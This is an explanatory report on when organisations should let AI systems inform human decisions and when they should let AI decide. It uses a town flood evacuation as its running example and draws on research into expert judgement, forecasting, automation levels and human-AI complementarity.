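# Augmentation versus substitution: using AI to support human judgement under uncertainty and complexity

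## What augmentation and substitution mean

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) in two ways when making decisions. In augmentation, an AI system informs, extends or challenges a person's judgement, and the person decides. In substitution, an AI system makes a decision that a person used to make; engineers usually call this automation. Banks face this choice when screening job applicants, military staffs when planning an operation, and town governments when responding to a rising river. Engineers and psychologists were already arguing about this choice in the 1950s, when the machines could do little more than calculate.

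Suppose a flooding river threatens a town, and an AI system uses upstream gauges, rain radar and traffic data to estimate that water will reach the eastern district in about five hours. The system augments the mayor's judgement if it presents this estimate, along with the streets most likely to flood and the weak points in the data, and the mayor then decides whether to order an evacuation or wait. It substitutes for the mayor's judgement if it sends the evacuation order to every phone in the district as soon as its estimate passes a threshold. The forecast can be the same in both cases, but only in the first does the mayor weigh the risk of sending several thousand people, some of them frail, onto dark roads against the chance that the levee holds. In the second, whoever set the threshold exercised that judgement months earlier, without knowing what the conditions would be that night.

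A mayor overrides the system when she rejects or changes its recommendation. Her reliance is how far she follows the system, and it is appropriate when she follows good advice and rejects bad advice. People often fall short of this because of what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine did not flag.

### Judgement, uncertainty and complexity

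Judgement means deciding what to do, including how to weigh the outcomes, when data and rules do not settle the matter. This happens mainly when a situation is uncertain or complex, and "uncertain" and "complex" have narrower meanings here than in everyday speech.

The American economist Frank Knight separated uncertainty from risk in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Under risk, a person knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. In one of Knight's examples, a champagne producer cannot say which bottles will burst but knows from experience what share of them will, and can book the loss as an ordinary cost. Under uncertainty, a person does not know the outcomes or cannot put well-founded probabilities on them. Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his works, who has no identical past cases to count. In the flooded town, the height of the river is a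 matter of risk because there is a century of gauge readings, but whether the levee will hold is uncertain if a contractor tunnelled under it last spring and nobody has inspected it since. An AI model may well print "12 per cent" for both, which hides the difference.

A complicated problem has many parts, but they do not change while someone works out the answer. Scheduling forty buses to empty three hospitals is complicated, and computers do it well. In a complex situation, the parts react to one another, so an action changes the situation in ways that are hard to predict. The evacuation order creates this kind of situation. Parents hear it and drive to the school first, the roads jam, some drivers turn round, and neighbours who see cars coming back conclude that the alarm was false. If the order proves needless, people may also be slower to obey the next one.

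### From Fitts's list to Engelbart's architect

The first well-known attempt to divide work between people and machines was the Fitts list, eleven statements in a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control by the American psychologist Paul Fitts and nine others. According to the list, people are better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. Machines are better at responding quickly and applying force precisely, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and erasing it, calculating and deducing, and doing many things at once. Researchers have since proposed many other methods, but de Winter and Dodou (2011) observed in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*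 that authors kept citing the list throughout the following sixty years.

Several of its entries are out of date, most clearly long-term storage. A deeper limit of the method is that it assigns each task to either people or machines. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, wanted them to work on the same problem together. An American psychologist who became one of the founders of interactive computing, he had tracked his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by finding papers, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements. In one case he spent several hours on calculations to make six experiments comparable, then saw the answer in a few seconds. He acknowledged that this was a sample of one. He proposed that people set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the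 results, while computers do the routine work in between. People would also handle very improbable events, because he thought their combined probability was often too large to neglect.

Licklider contrasted this partnership with systems that designers had meant to automate completely but could not, in which the remaining operators mostly help the machine. His case for augmentation depended on what machines could not yet do, since he conceded that they would probably outdo the brain at most things eventually. He expected a fairly long interim before then. An Air Force study group's estimate put it at about twenty years, though he allowed that it might last 500.

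The engineer Douglas Engelbart put less weight on that comparison. His *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) defined augmentation as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for their needs, and solve it. He pictured an architect working at a screen with a computer as his "clerk". The architect tries out a building on a hillside, the computer calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it. Engelbart named four means people use to extend their abilities: artifacts, language, methods and training. He wanted to improve the trained person and these means together, so an office that buys the software but doesn't change its methods or training has done only part of what he proposed.

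### Stages and levels of automation

Many arrangements lie between a mayor with a telephone and a system that issues orders by itself. The standard way to describe them comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which splits a task into four stages, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree. A system can therefore fully automate the early stages and leave the choice to a person, as in the augmented version of the flood case.

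| Stage | In the flood | Augmentation | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Reading gauges, radar and road cameras | AI | AI |
| Analysing it | Forecasting the water level street by street | AI | AI |
| Choosing what to do | Evacuate now, wait, or send people upstairs | Mayor | AI |
| Acting | Sending the alerts, changing the traffic lights | AI, on the mayor's order | AI |

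Parasuraman and colleagues used a ten-level scale for the degree of automation. At level 1, the computer gives no help. At level 2 it lists all the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before acting. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, at level 8 it informs them only if asked, and at level 9 only if it is programmed to. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

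Augmentation becomes substitution between the fifth level and the sixth. If the mayor is asleep, an evacuation can't start at level five, which requires the mayor's approval, but it goes ahead at level six. Keeping that approval from becoming a formality when minutes count is a separate problem. Systems at the lower levels still influence decisions. For example, a system that shows a military commander three courses of action (candidate plans for accomplishing a mission) has already discarded all the others. As Parasuraman and colleagues stress, automation changes what people do as well as taking work from them.

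### Reasons for each approach

Advocates of augmentation usually promise better decisions. They argue that a person knows things the data leave out and a machine can search further than a person, so the two together should do better than either alone. Researchers call this complementarity. Raisch and Krakowski (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Management*, reviewed three influential business books that urge companies to augment, one of which called it "the only path to sustainable competitive advantage". These are forecasts by professors and consultants, and the only way to find out whether a given pairing does better is to compare it with the person alone and the AI alone.

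Another reason is accountability. After a bad evacuation, an inquiry can question a mayor, and voters can remove her. Raisch and Krakowski argue that responsibility requires intention, which they attribute only to people, and that people can take responsibility only for tasks in which they keep some involvement and control. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) are much keener to treat AI as a partner, but in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* they agree that an AI cannot be entirely responsible for a decision.

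Augmentation also protects human autonomy by letting people keep deciding matters that concern them. Raisch and Krakowski draw here on Lindebaum and colleagues, who fear that automation replaces people's reflection on what they value with calculation by formal rules. Finally, augmentation preserves skill and work. A company that automates a task dismisses its experts or lets their skill fade, and may later have nobody on staff who knows how to change the process.

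The case for substitution rests on accuracy, speed and consistency. If a system errs less often than the person who supervises it, and she cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones, her corrections will on average make the results worse. Air combat shows the advantage of speed. In the AlphaDogfight trials, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, AI systems beat experienced pilots in simulated dogfights with manoeuvres faster than any human could manage, according to a June 2025 post from the Internet Governance Project, which itself argues for augmentation. Consistency means that similar cases get similar answers at any time of day. Raisch and Krakowski accept that automation has the advantage here, because people bring their biases to augmented decisions, which are therefore never fully consistent. However, a consistent system also repeats its errors, so one with a wrong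 figure for levee strength will make the same mistake in every town that uses it.

Better decisions, accuracy, speed and consistency are reasons based on performance, which varies from task to task and can change with the next model. The arguments from accountability and autonomy would still have some force even if the machine made fewer mistakes than the mayor. Much disagreement about augmentation comes from people who defend it on grounds of performance when they care about accountability or autonomy, and who then have few arguments left once the machine improves.

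### The automation-augmentation paradox

For one task at one moment, augmentation and substitution exclude each other. Raisch and Krakowski argue that over a longer time, or across several tasks, each tends to produce the other, and they call this the automation-augmentation paradox. (They define augmentation a little more loosely, as close collaboration between people and machines on a task.)

Their example for time is hiring at the bank JP Morgan Chase. Experienced personnel managers worked with an AI system for a year to find out what predicts good performance at that bank, and to remove predictors that were statistically biased or socially objectionable. The bank then automated the assessment of candidates to make it fairer, faster and more consistent. The model that replaced the managers at this task was built with their expertise, and they still choose among the candidates it puts forward.

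At the fragrance company Symrise, automating one task created new joint work between people and AI in the tasks before and after it. The company's master perfumers worked for two years with a system that searched a database of 1.7 million fragrances for links between ingredients and groups of customers. The system now generates ideas for new formulas without them. The perfumers first enter the customer's wishes and adjust them based on the system's output. They then choose a formula by smell and experience and refine the doses with the system, sometimes over hundreds of rounds.

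A system that supports a person in one task can also replace a person in another. Before the town had its forecasting system, the mayor would have phoned a hydrologist. The system augments the mayor's decision about whether to evacuate, but it takes over the hydrologist's decision about which forecast to believe. Calling a system "augmenting" therefore conveys very little unless the writer also names the decision and the person.

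Automation also needs revision as conditions change. If bankers come to need data-science skills that past employees lacked, a model built on those employees' records will select the wrong people. The bank will then need experts to rework the model, and it may no longer have them. Raisch and Krakowski also warn that augmentation takes long rounds of trial and error and often fails, and that managers who have spent heavily on it may respond to failure by spending more.

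The evidence for this is thin, consisting of published accounts of two companies with no controlled comparison in either case. The mechanism is plausible even without one. The prediction that the tension will persist is weaker, because it depends partly on what machines could not do in 2021. One supposed limit was that a machine can do only the task it was trained for. General-purpose language models have made that claim outdated, and by 2025 Lou and colleagues were describing systems that draft complex documents from ambiguous prompts and carry out work in several steps.

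### What "team" adds to "tool"

Systems like these are why many researchers now speak of human-AI teams. In the broad sense, a human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems whose contributions are combined in one decision or product. The mayor and her forecast would qualify, but most definitions are stricter. Lou and colleagues start from psychologists' criteria for a human team, which are common goals, assigned roles and interdependence, and they expect the AI to help coordinate the work as well as do its own part. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, find two features in the literature that distinguish a team from simple tool use: the members' results depend on one another's actions, and the team lasts beyond a single interaction. A mayor who glances at a forecast is using a tool. She and the system begin to resemble a team if, throughout the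 night, it also flags a nursing home she has left out, requests a decision on it and recomputes the bus routes when she answers.

The term "human-AI teaming" is still in dispute, partly because it is vague. Of 252 papers that Hughes and Habli examined, 111 used it only for the performance of some system that included people and AI, without describing the arrangement further. They sorted the final 53 experimental papers into five types: AI Assistant, Ad-hoc Dependency, Ad-hoc Forced Dependency, Paired Equanimity and Group Equanimity. "Ad hoc" here describes a team that forms for one event and then disbands. "Human-AI teaming" can mean a person and a face-recognition system that admit staff to a restricted building, or two people and an AI that photograph targets from the air. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings carry over from one such case to another, and they see no clear test for whether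 an AI is a teammate except that somebody perceives it as one.

The Internet Governance Project post objects to "teaming" on other grounds, arguing that the term treats people and machines as symmetric, like two candidates for the same job. It maintains that in war, new technology has replaced older technology and enlarged the soldier's role. When tanks replaced horses, for example, cavalrymen went on to do more varied work in tanks. The objection to symmetry is fair, given what even supporters of teaming concede about responsibility. But the history supports it less well than the post suggests, because horses and tanks, unlike some AI systems, do not recommend targets.

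A third difficulty concerns AI agents, systems that plan and carry out many steps on their own. In *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that shared norms and accountability constrain a human colleague's behaviour, whereas an agent may behave differently after a model update or a change in its instructions, sometimes without the user's knowledge. People can then agree with the agent about the situation but have effectively lost oversight of it. This argument is theoretical, not experimental, but it affects how to read the experiments. Before relying on a result about "teams", a reader needs to know who made the decision, whether the AI could change its plan midway, and whether the people had worked with it more than once.

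## Choosing which judgements to leave with people

A flood can require dozens of decisions, more than any mayor can make. Four questions help identify which decisions a person should keep, in a flood or any other situation. Does the situation repeat, with feedback, so that someone can learn to handle it? Does the person know something the AI does not? Does the decision require choosing between values? Must someone be accountable for it? The first two questions help determine whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right, and on this there is strong, long-standing evidence against people.

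### Experts against formulas

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical rules predicted the same outcomes, such as academic success or a tendency to violence. The rules were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. Some critics thought the comparison artificial, but according to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), an assessment of Meehl's work, he answered them convincingly.

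In 2000, Grove and colleagues extended the comparison to 136 studies, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the rules did better in 63 of these studies and the experts in 8, while 65 showed no difference. The rules did much better at diagnosing throat infections and at predicting suicide attempts, job turnover and the length of psychiatric stays.

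An experiment by Goldberg in 1970 helps to explain why. He asked 29 clinicians to classify patients as psychotic or neurotic from their scores on a personality test, using the profiles of 861 patients whose diagnosis was known. He then built a statistical model of each clinician, which estimated how much weight that person gave to each of the test's eleven scales. On new cases, the models almost always beat the clinicians they were based on. Each model used only the scores that the clinician had also seen, but it applied the same weights every time, whereas a clinician who sees the same file twice may reach two different conclusions. The accuracy gained from this consistency outweighed whatever the clinicians added by judging case by case.

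The evidence has limits. Nearly half the comparisons in Grove's review were ties, and the winning rules were still often wrong. Kahneman and Klein also reject the conclusion that experts are simply inept, since most of the tasks were noisy or very complex. The studies scored predictions against known outcomes, but did not test who should decide what to do about a suicidal patient once somebody has estimated the risk.

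### Does the situation repeat, with feedback?

Kahneman had spent his career showing how intuition goes wrong, and Klein had spent his studying experts whose intuition works. They expected to disagree, but they agreed that skilled intuition is recognition, in which something in the situation matches a pattern in memory. It therefore requires valid cues, meaning stable links between what a person can observe and what happens next, and long practice with quick, clear feedback.

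Fire commanders meet both conditions. Klein and his colleagues found that experienced commanders seldom compared options. They thought of one plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed it only if they saw a problem. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not say how. Through careful interviews, researchers identified the cues the nurses were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Stock pickers, by contrast, have almost nothing to learn from, because the market price already reflects any public information that would predict a share's value.

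People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed good at predicting which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked patients by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands, so his predictions came true because he infected them.

Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone's intuition is reliable. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure that he understood each one. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he continued to feel certain. Professionals can also be skilled at some parts of their job and not others. Auditors may be good with accounts receivable and poor at detecting fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. A fire chief with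 twenty years' experience of house fires may never have evacuated a district, so it is safer to assess skill for each kind of decision than to infer it from a job title.

A "yes" here is not enough reason to leave the judgement with a person, because a machine can also learn from a situation that repeats with feedback. Kahneman and Klein expect algorithms to do much better than people in two conditions. One is when the cues are weak, because an algorithm can detect them and use them consistently. The other is when the environment is almost perfectly predictable, as with automatic trains at an airport, because people's attention lapses. Between the two, experienced people can do as well as algorithms. Kahneman and Klein would leave decisions about personal loans to an algorithm, since few borrowers default and the warning signs are weak, and they say that automation has made these decisions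 fairer, faster and cheaper.

An algorithm isn't automatically the better choice when a person lacks practice. Kahneman and Klein list what an algorithm needs: the right variables, a reliable measure of success, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and conditions unlikely to change soon. Where these are missing and the person has had no practice either, skill gives no reason to trust one over the other. The person may still have to decide, but for other reasons.

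### Are people better when the future is uncertain?

The evidence that people forecast well under uncertainty was weak well before modern AI. Many advocates of augmentation nevertheless hold that machines do well with stable data and people do better under uncertainty. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, who did no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term forecasts. Later work found skill over shorter periods. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that "superforecasters", the best performers in forecasting research, could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

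AI has quickly caught up with top human forecasters. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, reported in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI models and projected that the models would pass them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems level with superforecasters on its own set of questions. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, in a field of hundreds, and other AIs came second and fifth (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*).

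Developers build the winning systems on general language models, which read the news and gather evidence much as a human forecaster does, rather than training them on data specific to each question. A body of similar cases, which was a reasonable requirement in 2009, is therefore less necessary now. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), an essay by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, accepts that models are worse than people at judging how things usually turn out. The forecaster now thinks this matters less than he once did, because people often use judgement to replace analysis they have no time for. Preseen's system had time for that analysis, and for one question it read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

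The same essay warns that tournaments like the Cup are closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests. This caution deserves some weight because the writer has a stake in the company. The contests differ even more from most real decisions. A tournament question has a list of possible answers and a date when someone can check them, which excludes much of what Knight meant by uncertainty, where nobody can list the outcomes.

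Decision-makers also need conditional forecasts. The mayor has to know what will happen if she orders an evacuation at two in the morning, compared with waiting until five. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the top superforecasters. Prediction markets have been slow to try these questions, so people have a short record on them too.

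An essay from Duke Corporate Education argues strongly for keeping people in charge of complex decisions because they can redefine a problem, invent an option without precedent and take responsibility for the choice. It concedes that people predict no better than machines in complex situations, and that neither predicts well. Uncertainty alone is no longer a good reason to prefer a person's forecast to a machine's, but it can still be a reason to keep options open or to distrust both.

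### Does the person know something the AI does not?

Meehl himself supplied the best-known case for overriding a formula. An equation gives a 90 per cent probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. It is sensible to override the equation here because the injury is easy to verify, almost settles the question, and is too rare to have appeared in the data used to build the equation.

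The tunnel that a contractor dug under the town's levee last spring is a weaker example of a broken leg. The forecasting system's data may well omit it, and the mayor may know about it from a council meeting, but nobody knows how much damage it did.

People too often decide that a case is an exception and override an algorithm when they shouldn't. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who appeared to hire against the test's recommendations made worse hires on average. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation when deciding whether to release defendants on bail. When they overrode it, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and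 most chose their overrides no better than chance.

A person can improve on a rule for yes-or-no decisions only by overriding it in cases where it is more likely to be wrong than right. If the rule is right 80 per cent of the time, overriding it in cases picked at random replaces a right answer with a wrong one four times out of five. Most unusual details don't come close to lowering the rule's accuracy below 50 per cent, but almost every case has one, and a vivid one feels like grounds for an exception.

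People keep making these overrides because they get poor feedback. A judge who detains a defendant never finds out whether that person would have returned to court, and a manager never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed. People can easily remember the overrides that worked because they see no evidence of the others.

The remaining 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness when they overrode it. A ban on overrides would stop them from using what they know. An organisation can look for such people by recording each override with its reason and, where the outcome can be observed, comparing it with what the rule would have produced. A good reason names a checkable fact that the system lacked and that would change the answer substantially. A bad feeling about a case does not meet this standard unless the person has a record of being right.

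People using a system built on a language model have an alternative to overriding it that Meehl's clinicians lacked. A fixed equation cannot take in a new fact, but a person can tell the system about the tunnel and ask for a new estimate. The person then supplies the fact without having to guess how much it should change the forecast. The weight the system gives the fact needs testing, particularly if its training data included no similar case.

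### When automation or augmentation pays

*Roles of AI in Collaboration with Humans*, a paper by Fügener, Walzner and Gupta in *Management Science*, puts these ideas into a model. For each task, the model takes the probability that the AI is right and the probability that an unaided person is right, converts both into odds (an 80 per cent chance is odds of 4 to 1), and divides the AI's odds by the person's. If the result, R, is above 1, the AI is better at that task.

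Two further numbers describe how the person uses advice. Let c be the share of cases in which someone who would have been wrong accepts correct advice. Let w be the share in which someone who would have been right accepts wrong advice. The model then gives two conditions:

- Augmentation beats the person alone when R is greater than w ÷ c.
- Automation beats augmentation when R is greater than (1 − w) ÷ (1 − c).

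Suppose a person is right 70 per cent of the time alone, with c at 60 per cent and w at 30 per cent. Paired with an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time, she reaches 80.2 per cent, just above the AI alone. If a new model is right 85 per cent of the time and she uses its advice exactly as before, the pair reaches 82.2 per cent, almost three points below the new model alone. If c and w are equal, so that she accepts good and bad advice equally often, both thresholds equal 1. Augmentation is then never the most accurate option, and whichever of the two is more accurate should do the task alone.

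Fügener and colleagues also add a "reallocation benefit" to the model, which is the value a person produces on another task once automation has freed her from this one. Including it moves many tasks from augmentation to automation. In one version of the model, people never beat the AI by more than ten percentage points on any task. A reallocation benefit of ten points is enough to automate every task in that version, except possibly some on which people are very good at telling right advice from wrong.

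The researchers tried the approach on data from an earlier experiment, in which online workers sorted 100 images into classes such as dog breeds. An image classifier got 77 of the images right. In simulations, giving every image to the AI raised accuracy by 8.9 percentage points over one unaided person per image, and giving every person the AI's advice raised it by 11.7. Assigning each image to whichever arrangement suited it best raised accuracy by 19.5 points. The AI handled the 64 easiest images alone, one person with AI advice handled each of the next 16, and groups of four or five people handled the 20 hardest.

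Replacing people with the AI produced 16.9 points of that gain, and moving the freed people to other images produced about 3. The contribution from augmentation was slightly negative. But these results depend on the people and the AI. Among people who were better at judging the advice, augmentation contributed 6.1 points. Where the AI was weaker than the people, full automation lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, while advice from the same AI raised it by 1.9.

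Sorting pictures of dogs is very different from governing a town. The images had right answers, the workers were not experts, and nobody had to justify a mistake to a grieving family. The model has no term for values or accountability, so it can help only with the two questions about accuracy. But it does account for the limits on a person's attention, which are often overlooked. For example, if the forecasting system handles routine forecasts, the hydrologist has time to inspect the levee.

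### Does the decision turn on a choice between values?

The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2017), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, treat recent AI as an improvement in prediction. They distinguish prediction from judgement, which they define as working out the payoffs of an action. This is only one part of judgement as this report has used the term so far. Their model has a safe action, whose payoff is always the same, and a risky action, whose payoff depends on events. Working out those payoffs takes effort, however good the prediction is.

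In the flood, waiting is risky, while evacuating is roughly the safe action because it costs about the same whether or not the water comes. Let C be the cost of evacuating, p the probability that the water reaches the district, and L the loss if it does while people are still there. The mayor should evacuate when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C ÷ L.

A mayor who considers a flooded, occupied district twenty times as bad as a needless evacuation should evacuate it if the probability of flooding is above 5 per cent. One who considers it five times as bad should wait until the probability passes 20 per cent. If the forecast is 12 per cent, the first will evacuate and the second will wait, though neither has misread it. They disagree about how to weigh deaths against the injuries, lost wages and lost trust that a false alarm causes, and more rainfall data cannot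 settle the question.

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, apply the distinction to war. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, where judgement means working out how best to act in line with one's goals and values. They argue that when machine learning makes prediction cheaper, the good data and clear judgement needed alongside it become more valuable, just as cheap printers raise the demand for paper. An army at war may have little good data or clear judgement. They conclude that relying more on AI will make people more important in war.

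The economic step is plausible but does not always hold. When a forecast is close to 0 or 100 per cent, both mayors would do the same thing despite their disagreement, so better prediction reduces the need for judgement. The need grows when better prediction opens up new choices. A mayor with only a rough regional warning has little to decide beyond whether to evacuate the town. With a forecast for every street and hour, she can evacuate some districts and not others, and has to weigh the interests of each. Better prediction probably opens up more choices in war than in most activities, because a commander who can locate more targets has more decisions to make about which to attack and at what risk to civilians.

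The step from "judgement matters more" to "people matter more" is weaker, because it assumes that only people supply judgement. AI systems now propose goals, options and trade-offs as well as probabilities. The co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, says that forecasting systems have begun to formulate their own questions about the future. Given enough examples, a machine can also learn to predict human judgement. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Prediction Machines* gives the example of a self-driving car, whose designers can ask what a human driver would do if a truck pulled out ahead. The review cautions that an army could not use records of people driving cars to work out how soldiers should drive tanks in battle.

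Goldfarb and Lindsay's conclusion now looks weak as a claim about what AI can do. An AI can produce a reasonable set of weights for lives, money and trust, and may do so more carefully than a tired official. But the conclusion still holds as a claim about who has the authority to decide. An AI's trade-off is a proposal until someone entitled to speak for the town adopts it, and a record of what past mayors chose doesn't show that they chose well, or that the current residents would agree.

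People can lose authority over a decision even when they formally make the choice. The Duke essay describes a 2026 study from the research organisation RAND that splits every decision into two parts. The first is structuring the decision, which includes defining the problem and the options, and the second is choosing among those options. Whoever structures the decision can determine the result before anyone chooses. Where values are at stake, people should therefore write down what they want to achieve, and what they would not sacrifice, before they look at the AI's options.

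### Must someone answer for it?

Only people can take responsibility, as Raisch and Krakowski argue, but a person need not decide every case. A bank can answer for its lending rule without having a manager read each application, as long as rejected customers can appeal. Rules suit decisions that are numerous, small and reversible. When a decision is rare, grave and irreversible, the people affected can reasonably expect someone to have considered their case.

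Naming the person responsible for a decision is only the first step. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some bail cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Her results are consistent with the explanation that a recommendation protects judges from some of the consequences of their mistakes. If so, the advice changed the judges' incentives as well as their information.

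### Five decisions in a flood

The questions about skill and private knowledge help settle who should make the estimates, and those about values and accountability help settle who should choose. When the answers differ, it is usually best to split the decision between the two parties, as in several rows of the table.

| Decision | Does it repeat, with feedback? | Do people know more? | Does it turn on values? | Must someone answer? | Who decides |
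|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water-level forecast | Yes, every few hours | Occasionally | Hardly | For the system as a whole | AI |
| Warning threshold | Rarely in one town | A little | Yes | Yes | Council sets it, AI applies it |
| Evacuation order | Rarely | Often | Yes | Yes | Mayor, with AI advice |
| Shelter allocation | Partly | About individuals | In the priorities | For priorities and serious errors | People set priorities, AI allocates |
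| Return date | Rarely, and harm appears late | Often | Yes | Yes | Mayor, with AI advice |

The forecast is the clearest case for substitution. Forecasts can be checked against the river within hours, year after year, and their accuracy doesn't depend on anyone's values. The hydrologist should report facts the system lacks, such as the tunnel or a broken gauge, but should not adjust the forecast by feel.

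The threshold for sending a warning is the ratio C ÷ L in another form. An AI can show the council how each threshold would have performed in the past. Over fifty years, for example, a threshold of 10 per cent might have produced eight needless warnings and one missed flood, and a threshold of 20 per cent three needless warnings and two missed floods. Choosing between them is a political decision rather than a technical one, and the council can make it in public before a flood threatens. The system can then send the warnings by itself, because telling people to pack a bag does little harm if no flood comes.

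The decision to order an evacuation stays with the mayor, even though she may have no particular skill at making it. She may never have ordered one, and the feedback she gets will be misleading, because residents will call a sound order a false alarm if the levee holds by luck. She should take the probability of a flood from the system but weigh it herself. She may also know that the road east is closed for a festival, or that half the district ignored the last order. If the system has not accounted for facts like these, she should enter them and ask for a new estimate.

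Allocating three thousand people to eleven shelters is, like scheduling the buses, mostly a complicated problem. But officials first have to decide whether keeping families together matters more than filling the nearest shelter, and who gets the few beds with backup power. Once they have set those rules, the AI can allocate places in seconds. Shelter staff then need the power to make exceptions for individuals, such as a woman whose violent former husband has been sent to the same shelter.

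Setting the return date is like ordering the evacuation, but the mayor has more time. AI can estimate how fast the ground will drain and which buildings need checking first. Mould and damaged wiring may take weeks to cause harm, so nobody learns quickly from a bad date. Every extra day away also costs families money they may not have. The mayor can spend a day or two hearing from residents and from the engineers who walked the levee, then give her reasons when she announces the date.

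## Testing whether the team beats the person and the AI alone

An evaluator can test whether people and an AI decide better together than either does alone by comparing three results on the same cases: people working unaided, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI's advice. The team shows complementarity if it scores higher than both the unaided people and the AI alone.

Many studies leave out the AI alone and report only that people did better with its help. That is a much easier target. Someone who is right 70 per cent of the time and copies every answer from a system that is right 80 per cent of the time gains ten points while contributing nothing. The comparison is still useful where the law or professional ethics requires a person to decide, because the real choice is then between an aided person and an unaided one. But it can't show that keeping the person makes the decisions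 more accurate. (Researchers often call this weaker result "human augmentation" and use "synergy" for complementarity, so a paper can report successful augmentation by an AI that would have done better without the person.)

### A worked example

Suppose a hydrologist and an AI system answer the same yes-or-no question about many streets: will this one flood tonight? She is right about 70 per cent of them and the AI about 80 per cent. Their errors are independent, so the AI does equally well on the streets she gets right and the streets she gets wrong. Multiplying the probabilities gives four groups:

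- Both are right on 56 per cent of streets (0.7 × 0.8).
- Only the AI is right on 24 per cent (0.3 × 0.8).
- Only the hydrologist is right on 14 per cent (0.7 × 0.2).
- Neither is right on 6 per cent (0.3 × 0.2).

If she never changes an answer that the AI agrees with, the advice matters only where one of them is right and the other wrong. Let r be the share of streets in the "only the AI" group on which she follows the AI, and s the share in the "only the hydrologist" group on which she keeps her own answer. Then:

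Team accuracy = 0.56 + 0.24r + 0.14s

Suppose she accepts 80 per cent of the AI's useful corrections (r = 0.8). If she keeps her own answer on only 30 per cent of the streets where she alone is right (s = 0.3), the team reaches 79.4 per cent, far better than her 70 but slightly worse than the AI. If she keeps it on 50 per cent of them, the team reaches 82.2 per cent and shows complementarity. The team beats the AI when the AI errors she catches (0.14s) outnumber the useful corrections she rejects (0.24 × (1 − r)). With r at 0.8, she has to keep her own answer on just over a third of the streets where she alone is right. The thresholds of Fügener and colleagues express the same condition in odds.

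If the AI is instead right 95 per cent of the time, it alone is right on 28.5 per cent of streets, and the hydrologist alone is right on 3.5 per cent. Even if she accepts 90 per cent of the AI's useful corrections, she must keep her own answer on more than 81 per cent of the streets where she alone is right, or the team will do worse than the AI. If she accepts fewer than about 88 per cent of the corrections, the team will do worse even if she keeps her own answer on every street where she alone is right.

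With the better AI, if r stays at 0.8 and s at 0.5, the team's accuracy rises from 82.2 to about 91 per cent. A study that compared the team only with the unaided hydrologist would show a gain of 21 points, up from 12, but not that the team was now four points less accurate than the AI alone.

### When errors overlap

Assuming independent errors is generous, because the same cases are often hard for both people and AI systems, such as when a sensor has failed or the photograph is blurred. The table keeps the hydrologist at 70 per cent, the first AI at 80 per cent, r at 0.8 and s at 0.5, and changes only how much their errors overlap.

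| How errors coincide | Both right | Only AI right | Only person right | Neither right | Team accuracy | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0% | 84.0% | 100% |
| By chance (independent) | 56% | 24% | 14% | 6% | 82.2% | 94% |
| More often than by chance | 64% | 16% | 6% | 14% | 79.8% | 86% |
| Whenever the AI is wrong | 70% | 10% | 0% | 20% | 78.0% | 80% |

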